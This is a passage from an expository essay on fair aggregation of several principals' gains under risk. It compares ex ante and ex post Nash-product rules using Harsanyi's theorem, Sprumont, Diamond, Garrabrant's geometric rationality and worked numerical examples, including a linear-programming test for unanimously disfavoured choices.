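In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) chose to maximise the expected geometric mean of users' rewards when training software that serves several users. In reinforcement learning, software learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from numerical rewards. Here, each user has a separate reward. Because the geometric mean is concave, its expected value can never exceed the geometric mean of the expected rewards. Fan and colleagues maximised the lower figure to avoid calling a policy fair when it is unfair in every run and fair only on average.

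In Fan and colleagues' example, one policy gives two users (1,0) or (0,1) with equal probability, and another always gives both users slightly less than one half. The geometric mean of the expected rewards is higher for the random policy, at one half. But one user gets nothing in every run of that policy, so its expected geometric mean is zero. Fan and colleagues' objective is the expected geometric mean, which is higher for the other policy. The random policy has the same gains as Nash's coin toss for an indivisible prize.

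Multiplying first also makes the computation harder. Fan and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best expected geometric mean in every problem, unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false. This holds even when the software's actions have no random effects, because the task includes the hard problem of dividing indivisible items among people. By contrast, they note that an efficient method can find the random policy with the highest geometric mean of expected rewards.

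How often a policy will run can help decide between the two objectives. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) write in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* that researchers generally average last when a single run matters most, and average first when a policy runs many times and its rewards accumulate. Two independent rounds of the Opposed gamble show why. Half the time, each principal wins one round, and their gains per round are (5,5). Otherwise they are (9,1) or (1,9). The expected geometric mean of the gains per round is therefore 4, up from 3 for a single round, and it approaches 5 as the number of rounds grows. Averaging first gives 5 even for a single round, as if the gains had already evened out.

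*Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026) takes expectations before multiplying, for a problem that need not involve repetition. It scores a random assignment by calculating how much each agent's expected utility exceeds what the agent would expect if every assignment were equally likely, then multiplying these expected gains. If any of them is negative, the score is zero.

### When multiplying first makes no difference

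The covariance formula implies that the expected product of two principals' gains equals the product of their expected gains if the gains are independent, meaning that learning one gives no information about the other. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (Igarashi and Oh, 2026) extends this to any number of agents who divide items of uncertain value. In its model, each item goes to one agent, an agent's utility is the sum of the utilities of the items received, and all these item utilities are mutually independent. The expected product of the agents' utilities then equals the product of their expected utilities for every allocation, so an allocation that maximises the ex ante Nash product also maximises the ex post one.

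Igarashi and Oh give an example in which this agreement may do little to reassure the people involved. Tina fishes for tuna and Sam for salmon, and they are dividing three fishing grounds. Two grounds each yield 5 tons of tuna and 5 tons of salmon. The third is unexplored, and for each kind of fish independently, it holds 1,000 tons with probability 0.01 and otherwise none. If Tina gets both known grounds and Sam gets the unexplored one, each expects 10 tons, for a product of 100. If each gets a known ground and Sam also gets the unexplored one, Tina expects 5 tons and Sam 15, for a product of 75. Both rules therefore rank the first division higher, although it leaves Sam with a 99 per cent chance of catching nothing.

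Even when the principals' utilities are independent, the other ex post rules can disagree with the ex ante rule. The first division's geometric mean is 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise zero, so its expected geometric mean is 1 and its expected log product is minus infinity. The second division has an expected geometric mean of about 5.7 and a finite expected log product, so both rules favour it.

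For three or more principals, pairwise independence of the gains doesn't guarantee that the expected product equals the product of expectations. Suppose that the gains are equally likely to be (2,2,2), (2,0,0), (0,2,0) or (0,0,2). Each principal is equally likely to gain 2 or 0. Any two gains are independent, but together they determine the third. The product of expectations is 1, but the expected product is 2, because the gains multiply to 8 in the first state and to 0 in the other three.

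Suppose instead that (0,0,0), (0,2,2), (2,0,2) and (2,2,0) are equally likely. Each principal has the same odds as before, and so does each pair, but at least one principal always gets nothing, so the expected product is zero. A decision-maker who has checked only the covariances can't tell these two options apart.

Igarashi and Oh also consider items whose uncertain value is the same for everyone, like a lottery ticket that pays the same amount whoever holds it. Their argument about the Nash product still works if the values of different items are independent, because the agents hold different items. It fails when one event affects several agents at once. A public research programme that succeeds or fails for everybody resembles the Shared gamble, for which the two rules give 25 and 41.

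Lumet and colleagues earlier studied a similar problem in which each object may turn out to be worthless, like a corked bottle of wine. The central authority knows the probability that each object is good but finds out its condition only after allocating it. They compared ex ante and ex post welfare under several ways of combining the agents' utilities, including the sum, the minimum and the Nash product.

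The ex ante problem is equivalent to one without risk, in which the authority multiplies the value of each object by the probability that it is good. In one of Lumet and colleagues' examples, two agents have expected utilities of 9.4 and 8.4, which multiply to 78.96. The expected product is also 78.96, because they assume that the objects' conditions are independent and no object goes to two agents. For the same reason, no allocation in their model can produce the gap in their example of (1,1) and (3,3), where the expected product is 5 and the product of expected utilities is 4.

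The minimum does not have this property, because the worst-off agent can differ from state to state. Lumet and colleagues developed algorithms that maximise either the ex post minimum or the probability that every agent gets a fair share, defined as at least 1/n of the value they place on all the good objects. The number of states doubles with each additional object, so exact solutions soon become impractical. Their improved exact method for the minimum solved only 7 of 100 problems with three agents and 26 objects within 30 seconds. For problems with 100 objects, they estimated the probability of fair shares from randomly sampled states, and quickly found allocations where the estimate was close to 1.

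One application Lumet and colleagues intended was sharing time on an Earth-observing satellite, where clouds can make a time slot worthless. They acknowledged that neighbouring slots may depend on each other, but assumed independence for simplicity. Suppose two countries share two morning and two afternoon slots, each worth 2 to either country if the sky is clear. The morning and the afternoon each have an independent one-half chance of being clear, and both slots in a half-day have the same weather. If one country takes the morning and the other the afternoon, each expects 2 and the expected product is 4. If each takes one slot from each half-day, each still expects 2, but their gains are always equal and the expected product rises to 6. The expected geometric mean also favours the second arrangement, by 2 to 1. The product of expectations is 4 either way, so a decision-maker using it would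 have no reason to choose the arrangement that keeps the countries equal.

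## Testing whether the rule can pick what everyone disfavours

Each of the three ex post rules can pick an option that every principal disfavours in expectation. A choice between Sure and one of the gambles is enough to show it:

- The expected product takes the Losing gamble over Sure, by 24.5 to 16, although each principal expects 3.5 from the gamble and 4 from Sure.
- The expected log product takes Sure over the Shared gamble, by log 16 to log 9, although each principal expects 5 from the gamble.
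- The expected geometric mean takes Sure over the Opposed gamble, by 4 to 3, although each principal again expects 5 from the gamble.

When all four options are available, the expected product and the expected geometric mean both choose the Shared gamble, and no other option gives either principal a higher expected gain. Only the expected log product still chooses a unanimously disfavoured option, Sure. A rule can therefore rank two options against everyone's preferences and still choose an option that no principal would want to replace, because a third option scores higher than both.

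### Harsanyi's theorem

The conflict doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered an observer who ranks lotteries from the standpoint of society. His theorem makes three assumptions:

1. Each individual's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so each individual maximises expected utility.
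2. The observer's ranking satisfies the same axioms.
3. The observer is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is.

The observer's utility for any lottery p must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant:

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b.

These assumptions allow some of the weights to be negative, and Harsanyi noted that ruling this out requires a further postulate. Mongin and Pivato's *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* states the theorem with a stronger Pareto principle, under which the observer also prefers any lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody. The weights can then all be positive.

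Harsanyi took his axioms from the economist Jacob Marschak. They are much like Nash's conditions on Mr Smith's preferences, but also require at least four lotteries, no two equally good. Continuity here means that if one lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is equally good. Harsanyi considered the axiom about swapping equally good parts decisive.

A rule that averages some finite number over the states satisfies the second assumption, so the expected product and the expected geometric mean both do. The expected log product does too if every gain is positive. A gain of zero, however unlikely, makes its score minus infinity, which breaks the axiom about intermediate lotteries. None of these rules is a weighted sum of gains, so each must violate the third assumption somewhere. The product of expectations satisfies the third assumption, because it depends only on expected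 gains, but violates the second, because it isn't the average of any number over the states. Fleurbaey concludes that anyone who wants a rule to favour equality must give up either expected social utility or the Pareto principle.

### From indifference to a unanimous preference

The argument behind the theorem also shows how to construct a bad case for any ex post rule that isn't a weighted sum. An ex post rule assigns a number W to each combination of gains and ranks options by the average of W. For two principals, W is g₁g₂ under the expected product, log(g₁g₂) under the expected log product and √(g₁g₂) under the expected geometric mean.

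Take any two combinations of gains, a and b, and a lottery that yields a with probability λ and b otherwise. Compare it with a sure option that gives each principal exactly what that principal expects from the lottery. Everyone is indifferent between the two, but their scores are

λW(a) + (1 − λ)W(b) for the lottery, and W(λa + (1 − λ)b) for the sure option.

If these scores are equal for every a, b and λ, then W is a weighted sum plus a constant. Otherwise, some pair of options has different scores even though every principal is indifferent between them. If we improve the lower-scoring option slightly for every principal, they will all prefer it. Since W is continuous, a small enough improvement still leaves that option with the lower score, so the rule rejects the option that every principal prefers.

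The three cases at the start follow this recipe. The Losing gamble has an expected product of 24.5, while its sure counterpart, (3.5, 3.5), scores 12.25. Improving the counterpart to (4,4) raises its score to 16, still below the gamble's. The Shared and Opposed gambles both have the sure counterpart (5,5), which beats the Shared gamble under the expected log product and the Opposed gamble under the expected geometric mean. In these two cases it is simpler to worsen the sure outcome than to improve the gamble, and the sure outcome still wins both times when lowered to (4,4).

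In *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, Coulhon and Mongin (1989) considered Harsanyi's proof faulty and replaced it with one based on the same idea. If the observer is indifferent whenever all individuals are, the observer's utility for a lottery can depend only on the list of individual utilities. When two lotteries are mixed, each individual's utility and the observer's utility are probability-weighted averages of their utilities for the two lotteries. The function from individual utilities to the observer's utility therefore preserves averages, and on a convex set every such function is a weighted sum plus a constant.

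Harsanyi's theorem concerns one fixed set of utility functions, and the weights may change if those functions do. Coulhon and Mongin also considered a rule that has to handle every possible set of utility functions. They required that the social utility of an option depend only on the individuals' utilities for that option, by the same formula for every option and every set of functions. The weights then stay fixed. A decision-maker with fixed weights needs to know how one principal's units of utility compare with another's, a comparison the product rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

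### Which part of the condition each rule breaks

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove the theorem in two main steps by dividing fruit between two people. In the first, a coin toss gives either both people the fruit they like or both a fruit they dislike. Each person values this toss as much as one that gives exactly one of them the preferred fruit, so the observer must be indifferent between the two tosses. In the second step, only one person's fruit changes, and the observer must follow that person's preferences.

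The table applies both steps to gains of 1 and 9. Both principals are indifferent in each comparison, so a rule consistent with their indifference must give equal scores.

| Rule | Shared gamble against Opposed gamble | Even odds of (1,1) or (9,1) against a sure (5,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected product | 41 to 9 | 5 to 5 |
| Expected log product | log 9 to log 9 | log 3 to log 5 |
| Expected geometric mean | 5 to 3 | 2 to 2.24 |

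The expected product fails only the first comparison and the expected log product only the second, while the expected geometric mean fails both.

The first failure is harder to explain away because it occurs whether the figures are utilities, money or years of life. The Shared and Opposed gambles offer each principal the same odds of the same amounts, so principals who care only about their own amounts are indifferent between them, whatever their attitude to risk. The expected log product's failure does depend on what the figures measure. If they are amounts of money and the principals have logarithmic utility, the first principal prefers the sure 5 to the gamble. The second gets 1 either way, so the rule is only following the first principal's preference when it ranks the sure option higher.

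Amartya Sen raised a related doubt about Harsanyi's theorem. Its utilities come from choices between lotteries and need not measure how well off people are. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, if a person's utility is a concave function of well-being, such as its square root, adding up utilities gives priority to the worse off and still satisfies ex ante Pareto. The theorem therefore allows some rules that are not linear in well-being, provided they are linear in the utilities that describe each person's preferences under risk.

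### How many options the argument needs

The construction assumes that the decision-maker could face both the lottery and its slightly altered sure counterpart. Harsanyi's proof needed more, because it took for granted that any outcome for one person can occur together with any outcome for another. Michael Resnik pointed out this assumption in 1983, and Harsanyi made it explicit only in 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk find it harmless, because an ethical theory can consider cases that are merely possible. Other proofs do not need it, including the one in *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985).

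Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2003), in *Harsanyi's social aggregation theorem*, get the variety from people's utilities instead. In their version, the states have fixed probabilities that everyone shares, and there may be as few as three alternatives, but the rule has to work for every set of utilities people might attach to them. With an axiom of impartiality between individuals, they arrive at the unweighted sum.

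If the decision-maker's options are more limited, the rule may never pick one that everyone disfavours. When the principals' gains are positive and independent in every option, the expected product equals the product of expectations, so the rule can't rank an option first if another gives everyone a higher expected gain. Maximising the expected geometric mean also avoids the problem if, in each state, all the principals gain the same amount.

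When each principal's gain has only two possible values, the expected log product cannot pick an option that everyone disfavours, but the other two rules can. Suppose that each principal has a project that yields a gain of 1 if it fails and 9 if it succeeds, and that the options differ only in the chances of success. The average logarithm of each principal's gain then rises linearly with the expected gain, because only two points on the logarithm's curve matter. The expected log product therefore ranks options exactly as the sum of expected gains does. The other two rules both prefer a 45 per cent chance of (9,9), with (1,1) otherwise, to the Opposed gamble, although each principal expects 4.6 from the first and 5 from the second. The scores are 37 to 9 under the expected product and 4.6 to 3 under the expected geometric mean.

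Even a piecewise linear rule can pick an option that everyone disfavours, because the weights can change from one piece to the next. Blackorby and colleagues give the example of a rule that ranks people by their utility in each state and gives more weight to those with less. For two people, the better-off person's utility counts for one quarter and the worse-off person's for three quarters. The Opposed gamble then scores 3 and Sure scores 4, so this rule also picks Sure against both principals' preferences. If the first principal were better off in every state of every option, each principal's weight would stay the same. The rule would then be an ordinary weighted sum and could not conflict with a preference they share.

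### How much everyone can lose

Under the expected product, the loss grows with the number of principals. Let n principals have identical interests, and let them choose between a sure gain of s each and a gamble that gives everyone M with probability p and nothing otherwise. The sure option scores sⁿ and the gamble pMⁿ, so the rule takes the gamble whenever

M/s > p^(−1/n).

Each principal would want M to be more than 1/p times s. The rule demands that much only when n is 1.

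| Number of principals | Prize needed for a 50% chance | Prize needed for a 10% chance | Prize needed for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 1.58 | 2.51 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 1.26 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.05 |

If the sure gain is 1 for each of ten principals, a 1 per cent chance that they all gain 1.6 scores higher under the rule, because 1.6 to the tenth power is about 110 and a hundredth of that is 1.1. Yet each principal's expected gain falls from 1 to 0.016. It can fall arbitrarily close to zero, since an even smaller chance of a somewhat larger prize can also score higher than the sure gain.

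Disagreement about weights can't justify this choice. Mongin and Pivato point out that the weights in Harsanyi's theorem are not unique when individuals have identical utilities, but in this example every set of positive weights ranks the sure gain first.

The number of principals depends partly on how the decision-maker groups people. If ten like-minded people count as one principal, maximising the expected product favours a 1 per cent chance of a prize over a sure gain only when the prize is more than 100 times the sure gain. If each of them counts separately, a prize 1.6 times the sure gain is enough. In versions of the rule that raise gains to powers, the sum of the powers has the same effect as the number of principals. When the powers add up to 1, a group with identical interests gets the choice it would make for itself.

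The expected log product gives up expected gains to avoid risk. It ranks a sure 3.01 each above the Shared gamble, which it scores the same as a sure 3. Each principal therefore gives up 1.99 of an expected 5, or about 40 per cent. When the principals have identical interests, their number makes no difference, because each adds the same amount to the score. The loss becomes extreme as the worst gain approaches zero. The rule ranks a sure 0.01 each above a gamble that gives everyone 1,000 with a probability of 99 per cent and nothing otherwise, even though the gamble is worth 990 to each principal in expectation.

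The expected geometric mean causes no similar losses when principals gain and lose together, but it does when a gamble helps one person at another's expense. Sure gains of 3.01 rank above the Opposed gamble, which scores 3. If a coin toss decides which of two principals gets 100 and which gets nothing, the geometric mean is zero either way, so the rule ranks a certain 0.01 for each above an expected 50 for each. Fan and colleagues' random policy is a mild instance, since the alternative they preferred lowered each user's expected utility only slightly.

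### A test by linear programming

If the principals accept the same probabilities, a decision-maker can test a particular choice without knowing which rule produced it. The decision-maker looks for a mixture of options (a lottery that selects each option with some probability) that every principal would prefer to that choice.

1. Compute every principal's expected gain from each option. Let Gᵢⱼ be the expected gain of principal i from option j, and let c be the chosen option.
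2. Let qⱼ be the probability that a mixture selects option j. These probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1.
3. Find the probabilities that make t as large as possible, subject to the condition that, for every principal i, Σⱼ qⱼGᵢⱼ − Gᵢ꜀ ≥ t.
4. If the largest t is positive, the choice is unanimously disfavoured. If it is zero, no mixture gives everyone a higher expected gain.

The largest t can't be negative, because a mixture may put all its probability on the chosen option. Step 3 is a linear programme, meaning that its objective and constraints are all linear in the unknowns, so standard software solves it quickly.

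The following menu adds two projects to Sure and the Losing gamble. The North project mostly benefits the first principal, and the South project mostly benefits the second. Each project has two equally likely results.

| Option | Possible gains | Expected gains | Expected product | Expected log product | Expected geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | (4,4) | (4,4) | 16 | log 16 | 4 |
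| North | (20,1) or (2,1) | (11,1) | 11 | log 6.3 | 2.9 |
| South | (2,4) or (2,10) | (2,7) | 14 | log 12.6 | 3.7 |
| Losing gamble | (0,0) or (7,7) | (3.5,3.5) | 24.5 | minus infinity | 3.5 |

The expected product chooses the Losing gamble, and a glance at the expected gains shows that both principals would rather have Sure. The other two rules choose Sure, which no single option beats for both principals. The linear programme for Sure is to maximise t subject to

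4q₁ + 11q₂ + 2q₃ + 3.5q₄ − 4 ≥ t for the first principal,

4q₁ + q₂ + 7q₃ + 3.5q₄ − 4 ≥ t for the second,

with q₁ to q₄ as the probabilities of the four options in the order of the table. The solution is to choose North with probability one third and South with probability two thirds. The first principal then expects (11 + 2 × 2)/3 = 5 and the second expects (1 + 2 × 7)/3 = 5, so t is 1 and Sure fails the test. For the Losing gamble, the same mixture gives a t of 1.5.

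No mixture can give both principals an expected gain of more than 5. With a weight of 0.4 on the first principal's expected gain and 0.6 on the second's, the weighted sums are 4 for Sure, 5 for North, 5 for South and 3.5 for the Losing gamble. A mixture's weighted sum is an average of these figures, so it can't exceed 5, as it would if both principals gained more than 5.

A choice passes the test exactly when some set of weights, none of them negative and not all zero, gives it the largest weighted sum of expected gains on the menu. *Harsanyiʹs utilitarianism via linear programming* (Mandler, 2005) uses the same kind of tool to give a brief proof of Harsanyi's theorem, and obtains positive weights by adjusting the programme to a stronger Pareto principle. But the theorem requires a single set of weights for all comparisons, whereas the weights in the test may differ from menu to menu. A rule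 that passes on every menu tried so far may still fail on another.

Offering the mixture as an explicit option wouldn't change what the ex post rules choose here. They score a mixture by averaging the scores of its parts, so it never scores higher than its best part. The mixture of North and South has an expected product of 13, between 11 and 14. The product of expectations gives the mixture 25 and Sure 16, so it would choose Sure only if the decision-maker excluded mixtures from the options.

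If the decision-maker can't randomise, or the principals would not accept a lottery, the test should compare the choice only with single options. Under that test, Sure passes and the Losing gamble still fails.

The size of t depends on the principals' units, but its sign doesn't depend on their units or zero points, because the test uses only differences between expected gains of the same principal. To avoid the dependence on units, the decision-maker can instead find the largest percentage by which a mixture raises everyone's expected gain, which is 25 per cent for Sure and about 43 per cent for the Losing gamble. However, this percentage depends on the zero points.

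Even if the result is zero, some mixture may be better for one principal and no worse for the rest. To check, the decision-maker can run a second programme that maximises the total of the principals' improvements without lowering anyone's expected gain. Changing the units of utility can change the size of this total but not whether it is above zero.

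## Multiplying expected utilities: what it guarantees and what it costs

The product of expectations avoids the fault that the three ex post rules share. Suppose that principal i expects a gain of aᵢ from option a and bᵢ from option b. If bᵢ > aᵢ ≥ 0 for every principal, then

b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ > a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ,

because every factor on the left is positive and larger than its counterpart on the right. The rule therefore never chooses an option when another option on the menu gives every principal a higher expected gain. The proof doesn't refer to states, so it makes no difference how widely the gains vary or whether they move together.

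If option b gives some principals higher expected utility than option a and gives none lower, b also has the larger product, as long as everyone expects a positive gain from it.

### What the guarantee depends on

The principals have to accept the probabilities behind the expected gains. If they don't, the inequality holds under the decision-maker's probabilities but perhaps not under theirs, and the rule can choose an option that they all consider worse.

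The zero point has to be low enough that nobody expects a loss, or the decision-maker has to exclude options with expected losses first. With more than two principals, it may be unclear what each would get without an agreement. *unpacking geometric rationality*, a December 2025 essay on the ideas of the researcher Scott Garrabrant, points out that two of three parties may want to work together without the third, but for simplicity it assumes that everyone acts alone unless all agree. Under that assumption, an option that gives three principals 4 each can win even if two of them could leave together and get 5 each. The guarantee rules out options that are worse for all three, but not options that two of them could improve on by leaving.

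The guarantee also covers only a single choice, made before the uncertainty resolves. If the decision-maker applies the rule again in each state, or separately to each of several decisions, the choices can together form a plan that every principal would have rejected beforehand.

Finally, the menu has to include lotteries. Suppose the only options are (9,1), (1,9) and (4,4). Their products are 9, 9 and 16, so the rule chooses (4,4). This is consistent with the guarantee, because neither of the other options is better for both principals. But both would prefer a coin toss between (9,1) and (1,9), which gives each an expected gain of 5. If the toss is on the menu, the rule chooses it, because its product is 25.

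The loss from excluding lotteries has no upper limit. If three options give two principals utilities of (1000, 0.001), (0.001, 1000) and (1.1, 1.1), the rule chooses the third, because its product is 1.21 and the product of each of the others is 1. Yet a coin toss between the first two would give each principal an expected utility of about 500.

In *unpacking geometric rationality*, the decision-maker chooses among all probability distributions over the available actions. Someone who maximises a single expected utility gains nothing from this freedom, because a mixture never scores higher than its best part. Under the product of expectations it can. If a mixture selects x with probability p and y otherwise, its product for two principals is

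(px₁ + (1 − p)y₁)(px₂ + (1 − p)y₂) = p²x₁x₂ + (1 − p)²y₁y₂ + p(1 − p)(x₁y₂ + y₁x₂).

The last term combines one principal's gain from x with the other's gain from y. For (9,1) and (1,9), it includes 9 × 9, the product of the two principals' best results, although no single option gives both of them 9. With even odds, the three terms are 2.25, 2.25 and 20.5, which sum to 25.

Finding the best lottery is not much harder than finding the best single option. The logarithm of the product of expected gains is a concave function of the lottery's probabilities, so a search that keeps improving the lottery can't get stuck at an inferior one.

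### Weights that depend on the menu

When the menu includes all lotteries, the option with the largest product also maximises a weighted sum of expected gains. Let mᵢ be principal i's expected gain from the chosen option, and suppose that all of these gains are positive. Take any alternative, with expected gains yᵢ. A lottery that selects the alternative with a small probability ε, and the chosen option otherwise, gives principal i an expected gain of

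mᵢ + ε(yᵢ − mᵢ) = mᵢ × [1 + ε(yᵢ/mᵢ − 1)].

For small ε, the product therefore changes by a proportion of about

ε × [(y₁/m₁ − 1) + … + (yₙ/mₙ − 1)].

If the expression in brackets were positive, a small enough ε would raise the product, and the chosen option wouldn't be the best. Hence

y₁/m₁ + … + yₙ/mₙ ≤ n.

The chosen option scores n, because each of its ratios is 1. It therefore maximises the weighted sum of the principals' expected gains in which each principal's weight is 1 divided by their expected gain from the chosen option.

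Since these weights are all positive, the chosen option always passes the linear-programming test, and no lottery helps one principal without hurting another. If we divide each principal's gains by the gain that principal expects from the chosen option, everybody gets 1 from that option and no option gives everybody more. On these scales, the chosen option has both the largest sum and the largest minimum.

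The decision-maker doesn't know the weights before solving the problem, because they depend on which options are available. With (9,1), (1,9), (4,4) and their lotteries, the rule selects the coin toss between the first two, which gives expected gains of (5,5), so the principals have equal weights. On the earlier menu, the expected gains were (11,1) for North, (2,7) for South, (4,4) for Sure and (3.5,3.5) for the Losing gamble. The rule selects North with a probability of about 47 per cent and South otherwise. This gives the first principal an expected gain of 6.25 and a weight of 0.16, and the second an expected gain of 4.17 and a weight of 0.24. A unit of gain therefore counts one and a half times as much for the second principal as for the first. The weighted sums are 2 for North, 2 for South, 1.6 for Sure and 1.4 for the Losing gamble.

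As long as the zero points stay fixed, adding an option doesn't change how the product ranks the existing ones. The weights on the principals' utilities change because the rate at which the rule trades one principal's utility against another's depends on how much utility each already expects.

On both menus, the weighted sum gives the chosen lottery the same score as the two options it mixes, so a decision-maker who knew the weights still couldn't recover the choice by maximising the sum. The essay *Total utilitarianism is fine* makes a related point about straight frontiers, where one principal's gain always reduces the other's utility by the same amount. A product with suitable powers can select any point on such a frontier. If two principals divide 10 units, for example, powers of 0.7 and 0.3 make (7,3) the unique best division. A weighted sum either gives everything to one principal or,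 with equal weights, is indifferent between all divisions.

The essay also cautions that this kind of argument shows only that a group can reach an efficient outcome by maximising a weighted sum, not that it must choose this way. To show that it must, Harsanyi had to assume that the group's own ranking satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, and the product of expectations violates one of them.

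### Preferring a coin toss to both of its results

Suppose outcome x gives two principals gains of (1,0) and outcome y gives them (0,1), as in Nash's example of an indivisible prize. The product rule ranks a fair coin toss above either outcome, whereas the sum of expected gains is 1 in all three cases.

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a case like this to criticise utilitarianism. If society chooses x, the second person has no chance of a good result, while a coin toss gives both people a fair chance. Diamond concluded that society could reasonably prefer the toss, even though it would be indifferent between x and y. Sprumont defends the product rule with a variant of this argument, that the toss seems more equitable beforehand because it gives both people a chance of their favourite outcome.

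A utilitarian could use fairness to break the tie, but only when the sums are exactly equal. If x gives the first principal 1.01, the sum is 1.01 for x and 1.005 for the toss, so a utilitarian would choose x. Maximising the product still selects the toss, which has a product of 0.2525, compared with zero for x.

Under the product rule, a lottery between a good option and a lower-ranked one can also score higher than the good option alone. Suppose two options give two principals gains of (8,2) and (2,5), with products of 16 and 10. The best lottery selects (8,2) with probability two thirds and (2,5) with probability one third. The expected gains are then 6 and 3, with a product of 18. Compared with choosing (8,2) outright, the first principal's expected gain falls by a quarter and the second's rises by half.

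Diamond's argument is convincing only to someone who thinks a chance of winning matters even to the person who then loses. Someone who cares only about final results has no reason to prefer the toss, since it can lead only to x or y. The preference is also hard to act on consistently, because once the coin has landed, the same reasoning seems to favour tossing it again.

### When the ranking depends on other states

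A strict preference for the toss conflicts with the independence condition of expected utility theory. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk state it, if one prospect is better than another, adding a chance of a third prospect to both doesn't change which is better.

Sprumont works through similar conflicts in Leonard Savage's theory, where people attach their own probabilities to states and choose between acts, which assign an outcome to every state. Savage's axiom P2 requires that when two acts have the same result unless a certain event occurs, their ranking doesn't depend on what that shared result is. Sprumont's counterexample uses outcomes x and y, with gains of (1,0) and (0,1) as before, and an event to which both people assign a probability of one half.

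| Outcome if the event occurs | Outcome otherwise | Expected gains | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | y | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/4 |
| y | y | (0, 1) | 0 |
| x | x | (1, 0) | 0 |
| y | x | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/4 |

In the first two rows, the shared result is y and the rule prefers x in the event. In the last two rows, x and y are swapped.

Axiom P3 requires that if one outcome is better than another, replacing the worse outcome with the better one in some event improves the whole act, unless the event doesn't matter. To show a violation, Sprumont adds an outcome w, worth one half to each person. When the outcome is certain, w beats y by 1/4 to 0. Now suppose that x happens if the event does not occur. Choosing w for the event gives expected gains of 3/4 and 1/4, with a product of 3/16, while choosing y gives 1/2 each, with a product of 1/4. The rule therefore ranks y above w in the event, because y compensates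 the second person for what x gives the first.

Sprumont replies that Savage proposed his axioms as standards for an individual. A social preference summarises the preferences of several people, and the reasons for it may not carry over to another comparison. In the table, the reason for preferring the first row to the second is that both people get a chance. P2 requires society to prefer the third row to the fourth, but the same reason supports the opposite preference. When everyone has the same preferences over acts, the product rule reproduces them and satisfies all of Savage's axioms. Sprumont suggests that society can be more rational when its members agree.

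He also proposes a weaker version of P2, which applies only if everyone is indifferent between the old shared result and the new one. Such a replacement doesn't change anyone's expected gain, so the product rule satisfies this version.

A fair group might violate the axioms for the reason given in the reply, but doing so makes planning harder. Under expected utility theory, a decision-maker can plan for one event at a time. Under the product rule, a health department planning for an epidemic would first have to know how much utility each group expects if there is no epidemic. An error in that estimate could reverse the department's choice of emergency plan.

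### A worse result in every state

The rule also violates statewise dominance. It ranks the Opposed gamble above Sure, by 25 to 16. Yet the gamble ends in (9,1) or (1,9), each with a product of 9, while Sure ends in (4,4), with a product of 16. The decision-maker therefore knows before the coin lands that the result will be worse than Sure by the rule's own standard for certain outcomes.

No other way of averaging would avoid the problem, because the following requirements can't all hold:

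- Rank (4,4) above both (9,1) and (1,9).
- Satisfy ex ante Pareto.
- Satisfy statewise dominance.

If (4,4) is better than either result of the gamble, statewise dominance requires ranking Sure above the gamble. But both principals expect 5 from the gamble and 4 from Sure, so ex ante Pareto requires the opposite ranking. The utilitarian sum rejects the premise that (4,4) is better than either result, since it ranks (9,1) above (4,4) by 10 to 8. The three ex post rules violate ex ante Pareto, which Fleurbaey also recommends giving up, based on a dominance argument. The product of expectations violates statewise dominance.

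This conflict arises only if the principals' interests diverge somewhat. If their gains are always in the same proportion, an option with a larger product in every state gives each principal a larger gain in every state, and so a larger expected gain. The rule then satisfies statewise dominance.

### An average over who one might be

Garrabrant defends these departures from expected utility theory in a series of essays on what he calls geometric rationality. As *unpacking geometric rationality* explains, he imagines choosing behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which of the principals one is. The chooser is then uncertain about two things: who they are and how the world will turn out. Garrabrant takes an ordinary average over how the world might turn out and a geometric average over who one might be. If pᵢ is the probability of being principal i, an option's score is

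E[g₁]^p₁ × E[g₂]^p₂ × … × E[gₙ]^pₙ.

With equal probabilities, this score ranks options in the same order as the product of expected utilities. Unequal probabilities give some principals more weight than others, and the essay compares this to a company where some people hold more voting shares.

The same two kinds of average also yield most of the other rules discussed so far.

| How to average | Ranks options like | Sure | Shared gamble | Opposed gamble | (9,1) for certain |
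|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average over states, then geometric over principals | Product of expectations | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Geometric average over principals, then ordinary over states | Expected geometric mean | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Geometric average over both | Expected log product | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ordinary average over both | Utilitarian sum | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Garrabrant's rule agrees with the utilitarian sum on the three options that give the principals equal expected gains. It differs on (9,1), which gives one principal a much larger expected gain than the other.

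He treats the two kinds of uncertainty differently for reasons of fairness. A principal who accepts a worse result in one state for a better one in another bears the possible loss and has the chance of the gain, but when the decision-maker trades one principal's expected gain for another's, one person loses so that someone else can benefit. Taking the ordinary average first also leaves each principal's attitude to risk intact.

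The veil of ignorance doesn't by itself support maximising the product. Someone with an equal chance of being each principal, who maximised expected utility over that chance as well as over outcomes, would maximise the sum of the principals' utilities. The argument for the product has to rest on fairness between the principals or on the difficulty of comparing their units of utility.

*unpacking geometric rationality* suggests that taking logarithms would turn Garrabrant's chooser into an ordinary maximiser of expected utility. This is true only for the uncertainty about identity. The rule takes the logarithm of each principal's expected gain, which is log 5 for each principal in the Shared gamble. Someone maximising the expected logarithm of the gains would instead use log 3, the average of log 1 and log 9. The essay itself treats the chooser as violating independence, which no maximiser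 of expected utility does.

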